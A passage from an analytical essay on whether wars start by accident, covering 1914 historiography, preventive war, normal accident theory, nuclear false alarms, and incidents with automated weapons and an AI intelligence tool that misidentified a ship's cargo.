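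His evidence concerns what the leaders knew. The Russians tried to keep their early preparations secret, which they would have had no reason to do if they had thought them harmless. A Russian document from 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while the army got ready. The Germans kept encouraging Austria because they believed that Russia was bluffing. When the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned on 29 July that Russia was partially mobilising, he reversed himself and at three o'clock the next morning demanded that Austria accept a negotiated settlement. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, had by then offered to obtain satisfaction for Austria at Serbia's expense. On 31 July Grey was willing to go further and tell France and Russia that Britain would stay out if they refused a reasonable German proposal, but it was too late because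 news of Russia's general mobilisation had reached Berlin.

A military measure cut short a negotiation that might have succeeded, which may seem to support Taylor. Trachtenberg accepts that this argument is "largely correct", but he objects that there was hardly any negotiation until the armies began to move. No one in any capital had given much thought to the terms of a settlement. Bethmann changed course because the danger had become real, so the Russian measures that ended the talks had also brought them about. This is Schelling's rocking boat, except that several governments were adding to the risk of war and one was hiding how much it added.

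Trachtenberg therefore rejects the view that military forces suddenly overwhelmed a healthy political process. He still thinks events could easily have turned out differently. Russia moved too fast with its army, and Britain moved too slowly with its diplomacy.

The political scientist Dale Copeland and the historian Stephen Schuker think even this account is too kind to Germany. Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, because it might be their last chance to fight before Russia became too strong. He thinks France and Russia mobilised only once they saw that Germany was bent on war, so the exact sequence of mobilisations is a distraction. Trachtenberg anticipates this argument by pointing to similar thinking on the other side. France's second-ranking general wrote on 30 July that, strategically, France would never find a better occasion.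 On 6 August, days into the war, the French president, Raymond Poincaré, thought the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept an American offer of mediation.

Somebody chose war in both accounts, but the dispute matters for structural risk. If Copeland is right, a different government in Berlin would probably have kept the peace, and Germany was mostly responsible for the danger by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test. If Trachtenberg is right, new leaders in Berlin would have faced rivals who made much the same calculations as the old leaders.

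A century of research has not settled whether the First World War began without a decision to fight. In *The Outbreak of the First World War*, Levy and Vasquez quote the historian Paul Kennedy's remark that there is so much data on the war that strategists can find support for any hypothesis they already hold. Other wars are worth examining for that reason.

### Blainey and the wars since 1700

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that no war is accidental. He accepted that leaders often fail to foresee how long and bloody a war will be, and that the losers do not intend to lose. Kirkus Reviews noted when the book came out that he had studied every international war since 1700.

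Blainey's main evidence is what leaders expected. According to his publisher, Simon & Schuster, he found that those who decided on war usually held contradictory beliefs. Either both sides expected to win, or one expected to win and the other expected at least to avoid defeat. He concluded that war is a dispute about the measurement of power. Countries fight when they disagree about which is stronger, and make peace when fighting has brought them to rough agreement. If leaders go to war because they expect to gain from it, an accident isn't needed to explain the war.

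The finding shows that leaders made decisions, but also that many of these decisions rested on a mistake, because two enemies cannot both win. Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, makes the same distinction as Blainey in a 2014 article for Project Syndicate. He says that the governments of 1914 miscalculated the length and depth of the war, and that this is different from an accidental war. That seems right as a matter of definition. But it would not do much to reassure someone who worries about AI giving leaders a false picture of the battlefield, since Blainey found that leaders misjudged their chances at the start of most wars.

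Blainey's theory also fits 1914 less well than one might expect. Moltke said that Germany was "still more or less a match" for its enemies but would not be in two or three years. The Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, took a hard line in official meetings but quietly made sure Sazonov knew how weak Russia was. Neither man seems to have overestimated his country's strength. Both feared what would happen if they backed down or waited.

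### Reiter's three pre-emptive wars

Fear of waiting can take two forms, which have very different historical records. A *pre-emptive* war begins because a state expects to be attacked very soon, as in Schelling's first-strike game. A *preventive* war begins because a state thinks it will have to fight eventually and would rather fight now than in a few years, when it expects to be weaker.

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the American political scientist Dan Reiter examined the wars between states since 1816 and found three that were pre-emptive, meaning that they broke out mainly because the attacker believed it would soon be attacked. Germany attacked in 1914 as Russia mobilised. China sent its army into Korea in the autumn of 1950 as United Nations forces approached the Chinese border. Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, about three weeks after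 Egyptian troops began to gather in Sinai.

Even the First World War is a doubtful example of a war that began without a decision to fight. Bethmann later admitted that it had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war. He also said that German policy had been strongly influenced by the soldiers' claim that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914, but not two years later.

Reiter's explanation for the small number is mainly political. A state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose allies abroad and support at home. Poincaré kept French troops ten kilometres behind the border in the last days of the crisis. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, he wanted to prevent any inadvertent incident from undermining France's claim, before its own people and the British, that Germany was the aggressor. Israel's prime minister, Golda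 Meir, refused a pre-emptive air strike on the morning of 6 October 1973, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, because she was afraid of losing American help. In the first-strike game, these political losses add to *a*, the successful attacker's loss, so leaders who care about blame will tolerate much more fear without striking than they would if only military losses counted.

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* estimates that 29 per cent of 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon, or about 23, were pre-emptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. This higher count is compatible with Reiter's three pre-emptive wars if most of the 23 were preventive, although the two studies use different lists of wars, so one can't simply subtract his three. The range also shows how much the count depends on a scholar's judgement about why a government attacked.

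For military AI, this suggests that the fear of falling behind over several years may deserve more attention than the fear of an imminent surprise attack. A government that expects its rival's AI to make its own forces obsolete by 2030 has a motive for preventive war and plenty of time to act on it.

First-strike advantages can also matter in wars that nobody would count as pre-emptive. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that such advantages rarely exceed the costs of fighting, but even a small one reduces the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war. This makes other disputes, such as those over territory, harder to settle peacefully. If war followed, it would look like an ordinary war over territory, and Reiter's method would miss the role of the first-strike advantage.

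### Who put them in that position?

Jervis, who wrote the introduction to the 1914 debate, used to explain the Prisoner's Dilemma on the first day of his introductory world politics class. Each of the game's two players does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would do better if both cooperated. Occasionally a student asked who had put the players in this situation, which Jervis thought was a good question.

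Jack Levy, a political scientist who has written on 1914 for decades, concluded that war was already likely on the day Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated, given the alliances, the balance of power, the leaders' interests and their troubles at home. The leaders had a little room to manoeuvre, which shrank as the July crisis went on. Many of them also misjudged the kind of war they were choosing. Van Evera (1984) describes a growing belief before 1914 that wars would be short and decisive, a "brief storm" in the German chancellor's words. This belief accompanied the misplaced faith in attack that Jervis described.

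The war was still not an accident, and a defender of structural risk need not claim that it was, because structural risk concerns what made the decision to fight likely. Evidence that ministers met, argued and signed orders counts against Lloyd George but not against Levy. Evidence that a different person in the same position would have acted differently would count against Levy, and he has found some himself. The structure made war likely, but Levy (2021) argues that Franz Ferdinand, whose assassination started the crisis, was the most powerful advocate of peace in Vienna, and that a similar crisis with him still alive would probably have ended differently.

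In an essay on Taiwan, Pottinger and Turpin (2024) argue that accidents don't cause wars, and that fear of an accidental war could make Taipei and Washington so tentative that they weaken deterrence. They are right that a government that wants a war can find a pretext, but that doesn't mean that military incidents are harmless between governments that would rather avoid one. In 1914, Russia's secret preparations brought the moment of decision forward, and Grey's best offer arrived after it had passed.

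### What a record without accidents can prove

Even if the critics are right that none of those 79 major wars began by accident, the chance that a war is accidental could still be above zero. If each war had the same independent chance *q* of starting by accident, the probability of seeing no accidental war among 79 would be (1 − *q*)⁷⁹, which drops below 5 per cent only when *q* is more than about 3.7 per cent. The record is therefore compatible with up to about one war in 27 being accidental. There are far fewer cases to study for nuclear war. By the same reasoning, ten serious crises between nuclear states without a nuclear war would be compatible with a chance of up to 26 per cent in each. Near misses can reveal more about a rare event than its absence does, which is why scholars of nuclear risk spend so much time on false alarms.

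The other limitation is that leaders in these cases had time to change their minds, and they did, sometimes more than once. In 1914 nine days passed between the Austrian ultimatum and Germany's declaration of war on Russia, and in 1967 Israel's government had about three weeks to decide. Leaders have also used such time after incidents. An essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) cites an Iranian-backed drone strike that killed three American soldiers in January 2024, after which no war between the United States and Iran followed. Iran's massive drone and missile attack on Israel that April did not start a full-scale war either. Israel and Iran went to war in June 2025, but that war began with an attack that Israel had planned.

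The historical record is fairly strong evidence that governments have nearly always decided to fight before a war began. It is much less useful for judging weapons that could begin fighting before a government has met. The mobilisation plans of 1914 are the nearest precedent, and even they needed the Tsar's approval, which he withdrew for a night. An automated exchange of fire might start without leaving leaders time to reconsider. They would still have to decide afterwards whether to continue, and their past restraint is some comfort here, provided that the exchange is small enough to stop and that they can find out what happened.

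## Normal accident theory and the record of nuclear false alarms

Schelling's first-strike game does not explain the mistaken attack, which could have a cause unrelated to strategy. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents even if everyone who builds and runs them is careful. If nuclear forces are such a technology, a string of small faults could lead to war. Nuclear warning systems have produced many false alarms but no war, and scholars disagree about which fact matters more.

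### Complexity and coupling

Perrow developed his theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in March 1979. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the accident step by step. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and twenty minutes.

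In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before. The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

Perrow blames two properties of the plant. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see directly. *Tight coupling* means that parts are linked so directly that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, since an engineer can understand why it is failing even if she can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since if a lecturer falls ill, someone else can teach the class or it can wait. Systems with both properties are prone to normal accidents,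 and Perrow's chart of them includes nuclear plants, space missions and military early warning.

Perrow calls an accident "normal" only if it is built into the system, and such accidents may be very rare. Far more accidents come from the failure of a single component, which somebody could have prevented. He excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* from his theory because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them.

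Perrow doubted that better management could remove the risk, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of control, and an organisation can hardly provide both at once. Events in a tightly coupled system move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole, so control has to be central. Complexity requires local control, because only the people near a small, odd fault can make sense of it.

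Perrow argues that alarms, backups and automatic shutdowns, the obvious remedies, are themselves parts that can fail or interact with the rest of the system. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device, and at Chernobyl tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

### When backups fail together

A backup is less useful if it can fail for the same reason as the thing it backs up. Suppose a warning centre has two sensors, each of which wrongly reports an attack once in 1,000 checks, and it raises the alarm only when both report one. If their errors are independent, the centre will raise a false alarm once in a million checks. Now suppose that both signals pass through one computer, and that a fault in it makes both report an attack once in 10,000 checks. The false alarm rate rises to about 101 in a million. At one check a minute, false alarms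 would go from about one every two years to about one a week.

A third sensor would barely reduce false alarms. It would cut false alarms from independent errors to one in a billion checks, but the shared fault would still cause about 100 in every million. Each extra sensor that has to agree also makes the centre more likely to miss a real attack, the same trade-off Schelling described with planes and seagulls.

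Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when one event disables several safeguards at once. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which had 13 backup generators. The plant could cope with an earthquake or a loss of power, but the 2011 earthquake cut it off from the grid and sent a tsunami over its flood walls, which knocked out 12 of the generators.

*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, describes a military example. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber flying near its missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could look down and report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a communications line had failed. In January 1968 the bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. If it had hit the base, commanders might have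 lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, as they expected to in a Soviet attack.

### High-reliability theory and Sagan's test

Other researchers thought Perrow too pessimistic. Partly in reaction to him, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied how organisations that run dangerous technology avoid accidents (Dietterich 2018, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*). The US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers are a favourite example. According to *high-reliability theory*, their good record comes from constant training, a habit of learning from small failures, and deference to whoever knows most about the problem. The theory also offers an answer to Perrow's dilemma: a good organisation can be run from the top in normal conditions and let people on the spot take over when something unusual happens.

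Sagan described high reliability theory fairly. In a passage that *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes, he writes that its supporters believe organisations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties", and don't assume that people are perfectly rational.

High-reliability theorists argue that accidents can be made extremely rare, and normal accident theorists argue that they can't be made impossible. Both may be right, so the theories are hard to test against each other. Sagan looked at how an organisation behaves. He chose the US nuclear forces, which ought to have suited high-reliability theory well because they had money, disciplined staff and strong reasons to fear a mistake, and had never started an accidental war. He searched formerly classified archives for close calls, and asked whether backups had caught errors or caused them, and whether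 commanders had learned from what went wrong.

Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better than high-reliability theory. Perrow, who is not a neutral source because normal accident theory is his own, reads Sagan's work the same way and writes that it also improved the theory by considering group interests. Units inside the nuclear forces had interests besides safety to protect, so training was often ineffective, and after an accident they might learn nothing or learn the wrong lesson. In a conference abstract also titled *Limits of safety*, Sagan adds that new nuclear states will probably run even greater risks of accidents with their weapons.

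His method has a weakness that Perrow noticed in accident investigations. Investigators find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them, but nobody inspects the plants that had both conditions and no accident. A history of near misses shows that faults sometimes combined, but not how often the same faults occurred and did no harm.

### The alarms

Sagan describes two previously little-known false alarms during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On the night of 25 October, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills that week and assumed war had begun. An officer who had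 learned it was a mistake drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop them.

Three days later, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile heading from Cuba to Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. The predicted impact time passed without an explosion. The Air Force had turned this radar towards Cuba only that month, as an extra safeguard.

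The public record is much fuller for the false alarm of 9 November 1979. Screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, the cause was test software that had somehow passed into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault. Newspapers had instead blamed someone for loading the wrong training tape.

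In the White House memorandum *NORAD False Alarm*, William Odom (1979) passed on to President Carter Defense Secretary Harold Brown's top-secret explanation of the false alarm. Brown wrote that within sixty seconds officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed inconsistencies. For example, NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and detected none. Officers on an emergency conference call judged the attack false in under six minutes. Ten fighters still took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had "eliminated" the possibility of another such incident.

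Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, NORAD's computers raised another false alarm for a different reason. NORAD constantly sent out routine messages that reported "000" missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip apparently turned some of the zeros into twos, so the messages reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The satellites and radars again showed nothing, and commanders called off further action. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after officers had already found the alarm to be false, and it stayed up for several hours.

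On 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers to find the fault, there was another false warning of a missile attack. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some crews started their engines again. When Brown later wrote to Carter that NORAD couldn't get the suspected chip to fail again in tests, Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Brown also warned that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert.

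Sources disagree on the date of the most famous detail of these alarms. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was one minute from telephoning the president when he learned that a reported attack by 2,200 missiles was false. The National Security Archive dated this to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

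No comparable file on the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is public, so the account rests largely on what Stanislav Petrov later said. Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when new warning satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he didn't much trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

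On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast that resembled a missile from an American submarine. The rocket carried instruments for studying the northern lights. Norway had notified the Russian government by letter in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the portable terminal that links the president to his nuclear forces, for the first time. The Russians tracked the rocket for some minutes, until they could see that it wasn't heading for Russia. The sensors had worked properly, and the false alarm resulted from the failure to pass on Norway's letter.

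### How close the alarms came to war

Two surveys of such episodes reach opposite conclusions. In the Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Patricia Lewis and colleagues examined thirteen cases and judged the risk of nuclear use by mistake to be higher than most people had thought. They argued that individuals had several times prevented disaster by using their own judgement, sometimes against the rules. In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), Bruno Tertrais reviewed some three dozen episodes and thought that none, except perhaps the Cuban missile crisis, had come near to nuclear war. He credited cautious leaders and sound procedures, and saw little need for luck as an explanation.

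The documents on 1979 mostly support Tertrais. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball also describes a full alert. But Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any increased alert for US nuclear forces. Brown had a reason to protect his department, but he was writing secretly to the president, his own boss. Nobody called a Missile Attack Conference either, the level of emergency call that brings in the president. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, found that nobody had ever called one, according to an opinion piece on the defence website Warrior Maven that argues talk of a near miss is greatly exaggerated.

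The system passed this test because its designers had kept some errors independent. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, radars detect missiles in flight, and both could send their data directly to commanders. A fault in NORAD's computers could show missiles that weren't there, but it couldn't produce matching data from the satellites and radars.

Evidence that the organisation learned is much harder to find. Before the first alarm, NORAD officers had asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors had refused for lack of money. NORAD got one only after the alarms of June 1980. When the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", the Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply insulting. He wrote that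 false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. A month before the November alarm, as a later National Security Archive collection shows, a radar in Oregon had registered an incoming space object as a submarine-launched missile. Congress's audit office, the GAO, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and that fixing the chip, the test procedures and the facilities had cost over $16 million.

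Part of the dispute concerns conditions that happened to be missing. Sagan argues that the same alarms could have gone worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or a crisis had already put officers on edge. Perrow makes a similar point about industrial accidents. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have done similar harm. None did, because a catastrophe also requires conditions such as the right wind and a crowd of people nearby who have had no warning.

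The lack of a crisis may have been a good reason to disbelieve the screens, and officers might have checked harder during a real one, as someone who sides with Tertrais could argue. But a crisis can also make false alarms more likely and easier to believe. The pilots at Volk Field believed their alarm because of the Cuban missile crisis, and the Moorestown radar was pointed at Cuba because of it.

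Petrov's decision can support either normal accident theory or high-reliability theory. If he ignored his instructions, it was lucky that he was on duty that night. High-reliability theorists would say that an organisation that puts experienced people in such posts, and lets them overrule an instrument, has built a safeguard. Petrov could not launch anything himself and could only report to his superiors, who would presumably have looked for confirmation too.

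### Seventy-seven years without an accidental war

Nobody has started a nuclear war by accident in the 77 years since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and two rivals had nuclear weapons for the first time. By the same calculation as for the 79 major wars since Napoleon, this record is compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 3.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Yearly risk of accidental nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 50 years |
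|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 5% | 86% |
| 1% | 46% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 5% |

The record fits the bottom row best, but the middle row still gives it a probability of nearly one half. The calculation also assumes the same risk every year, although most of the danger probably falls in a few crises.

Counting alarms instead of years doesn't help much. If each of the seven alarms described above had the same independent chance of leading to war, seven peaceful outcomes would be compatible with a chance as high as 35 per cent. The documents on the 1979 alarm point to a lower chance than that for that alarm. The details of the near misses are useful because they show which barriers each alarm got through and which one stopped it.

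### Autonomous weapons and "normal AI accidents"

In all seven alarms, the connection between warning and firing was loose. Aircraft could take off within minutes, but they could also come back. People had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they used the time to check another sensor. The Soviet Union later tightened this connection with a system called Perimeter. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missile force if certain conditions held, such as nuclear explosions and no contact with the leadership. An autonomous weapon removes the delay altogether because nobody has to approve the shot.

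Scharre uses this point to extend Perrow's theory. He defines a weapon's *damage potential* as the harm it could do, if it went wrong, before a person could correct it. If a person must approve each shot, the damage may stop at one wrong target. An autonomous weapon could in the worst case keep firing until it ran out of ammunition. Weapons of the same type also run the same software, so they can all fail in the same way. If a hundred northern drones in the drone strait all mistake a turning aircraft for a missile, that is a common-mode failure, and a second drone sent to check the first would make the same mistake. An enemy also has a strong incentive to find such a fault and trigger it. Scharre accepts that testing and training reduce these risks, but thinks that failures are inevitable over a long enough time.

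The legal scholar Matthijs Maas extended the theory to machine learning in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), arguing that many AI systems may be even more prone to normal accidents than reactors or aircraft. These AI systems are opaque, so operators cannot see why they behave as they do, and when one is connected to other fast systems, an error can spread before anyone notices. Automatic safeguards add parts that can fail unnoticed, and they encourage people to trust the system too much. Deadlines and rivals also give developers aims that compete with safety.

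His best point is that operators of an opaque system may not recognize a near miss, and so may not learn from it. NORAD's officers could tell that something had gone wrong because their screens showed 200 missiles while the radar showed none. But if a program correctly identifies an airliner, nobody has a reason to investigate, even if it would have classified the plane as a bomber in slightly different light.

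Maas thinks normal accident theory applies less where people act on a system's output slowly, as with software that advises courts on prison sentences, or where everyone involved wants safety, as in hospitals. He thinks neither exception holds on a battlefield. That is probably too strong, because enemies can share an interest in avoiding a false alarm, and in 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a form of emergency message for nuclear incidents. Dietterich draws a more hopeful lesson from the same debate, arguing that in high-risk uses the people and the AI must together work as a high-reliability organisation, and that developers should design AI for that purpose.

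The extension has several weaknesses. Calling an accident inevitable "over a long enough time" doesn't specify how long. An accident expected once in ten thousand years is as inevitable as one expected once in ten years, but much less worrying. Opacity is also different from interactive complexity. If an image classifier mistakes an ambulance for a tank, a single component has failed, even if nobody can explain why, and better training data might fix it. Perrow's theory applies more naturally when that error combines with a badly worded order and a broken radio. Scharre counts the 2003 incidents in which American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft as normal accidents, although exercises had already shown that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft worked badly.

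In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding objects to both theories because scholars who apply them to military software look only at what armed forces do once the software is in service. By then, most of the decisions that matter for safety have already been made. One study of military aviation mishaps that he cites estimated that 70 to 90 per cent of those decisions are made in the concept stage. His example is a missile defence system that failed to stop an Iraqi Scud in 1991. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The defence system's clock became less accurate the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they didn't hurry to install it because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but Ding denies that this was a normal accident, since people understood the cause and already had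 a correction. He also doubts that a better culture in the Army would have prevented it.

The refusal to pay for NORAD's test computer fits Ding's argument at least as well as Perrow's. An accident that nobody on duty could have prevented may result from a choice officials made years earlier about what to buy and who would get to try it first.

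## Automated weapons and AI intelligence tools in the field

The false nuclear alarms all ended before anyone fired, but weapons and intelligence tools in the field have a deadlier record. Four incidents between 1988 and 2026 show different ways that machines and their users can go wrong: an American cruiser shot down an airliner, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly jets, an Indian missile flew into Pakistan, and American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Explaining each one requires separating what the machine did from what people chose, and considering how much pressure those people were under and how the injured side responded.

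### An airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran–Iraq War, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, and its route to Dubai took it towards the ship. About seven minutes after take-off, the *Vincennes* fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

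The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles against them. The US Navy's own inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed, though people often say that it mistook an airliner for a fighter. The system's recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily the whole way.

The mistake began when a sailor picked up a military identification signal and reported an F-14 fighter. He had probably left his equipment set to the range of the airfield, where it caught the signal of a military aircraft on the ground. Men in the control room then reported that the plane was descending towards the ship. Fogarty thought that stress had led them to distort the data unconsciously to fit the attack they expected. He also thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system alone.

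The equipment was partly at fault. The large screens in front of the captain showed where an aircraft was but not whether it was climbing. To find that out during a gun battle, someone had to compare successive numbers on a small readout.

The captain, Will Rogers, chose to fire after the airliner did not answer radio warnings and his superior agreed. He had reasons to fear waiting. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS *Stark*, whose crew never fired at it, and intelligence had warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday. But the captain of another frigate, the USS *Sides*, was tracking the same airliner and judged it no threat. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test, his judgment counts against blaming the situation alone, although the comparison is weaker because the *Sides* was not in the gun battle.

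The shot was accidental escalation in RAND's terms, because nobody in authority intended to attack an airliner. Iran's leaders said the attack was deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. Yet two weeks later Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution that it had resisted for a year. Some historians think the shootdown helped persuade Tehran that the United States was entering the war on Iraq's side. If so, the incident may have shortened the war. But Iran was already exhausted, and a stronger country might not react the same way.

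### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air-defence system built to shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing both crew members of a British Tornado on 23 March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the jet's flight path met very broad criteria for one. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, so it didn't answer the battery's electronic challenge. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, believing they were acting in self-defence.

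The crew followed their rules and training. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had in mind, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

The task force also considered how many opportunities there were for a Patriot battery to fire on a friendly aircraft by mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past as many as 60 Patriot units, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At a rate of one wrongful shot per million observations, two million observations would be enough to produce two fatal shootdowns. A thousand tests before the war would almost certainly have produced no such shot.

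The second shootdown comes closer to a machine firing without anyone deciding that it should. Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that crews kept their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. When a display showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. By his account, the officer chose to prepare for an attack, but the battery was in automatic mode, so its software fired without a further order once the launchers were ready.

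Neither shootdown escalated the war, because the victims' forces were allied with those who fired and could contact them directly. If a Patriot near a tense border had shot down a neutral country's jet, that country's government would have had much less reason to believe it was a mistake.

### An Indian missile in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile crossed into Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside the country. It damaged property but killed nobody. Pakistan said the missile was unarmed, and Indian and Western reports identified it as a BrahMos, which can fly at nearly three times the speed of sound.

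The incident shows how a nuclear-armed government behaved when its rival's missile landed on its territory without explanation, though AI played no known part in it. The missile flew for only about seven minutes, so Pakistan's leaders could hardly have agreed on a response while it was in the air.

India said nothing in public for two days, and then blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August its air force announced that a court of inquiry had instead found that three officers departed from standard procedure. The government dismissed them. The air force later told a Delhi court that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors plugged in. On the official account, the missile responded to a signal that should never have reached it, and the people involved deliberately took a shortcut but did not intend to launch the missile.

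Pakistan protested, asked why India had not warned it at once, and demanded a joint investigation, which India refused. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong. If so, Pakistani officers reasoned much as Petrov did in 1983, since a lone missile without a warhead made little sense as an attack.

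Restraint was easier because the two armies had been observing a ceasefire in Kashmir for a year. In May 2025, when India and Pakistan were fighting, India fired the same type of missile at Pakistani air bases, so an accidental launch that week would have looked exactly like a deliberate one. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said afterwards that the armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead.

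### The report on a Chinese ship

The most recent of the four cases is the only one that involves a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN published the article on 18 September 2026, based on unnamed sources. The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. This was especially alarming because the United States was fighting Iran partly to keep it from getting nuclear weapons.

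The information behind it came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, and concerned the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. According to Ynetnews, citing CNN, a special operations analyst gave this information to a chatbot, which combined public sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the material on the ship. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

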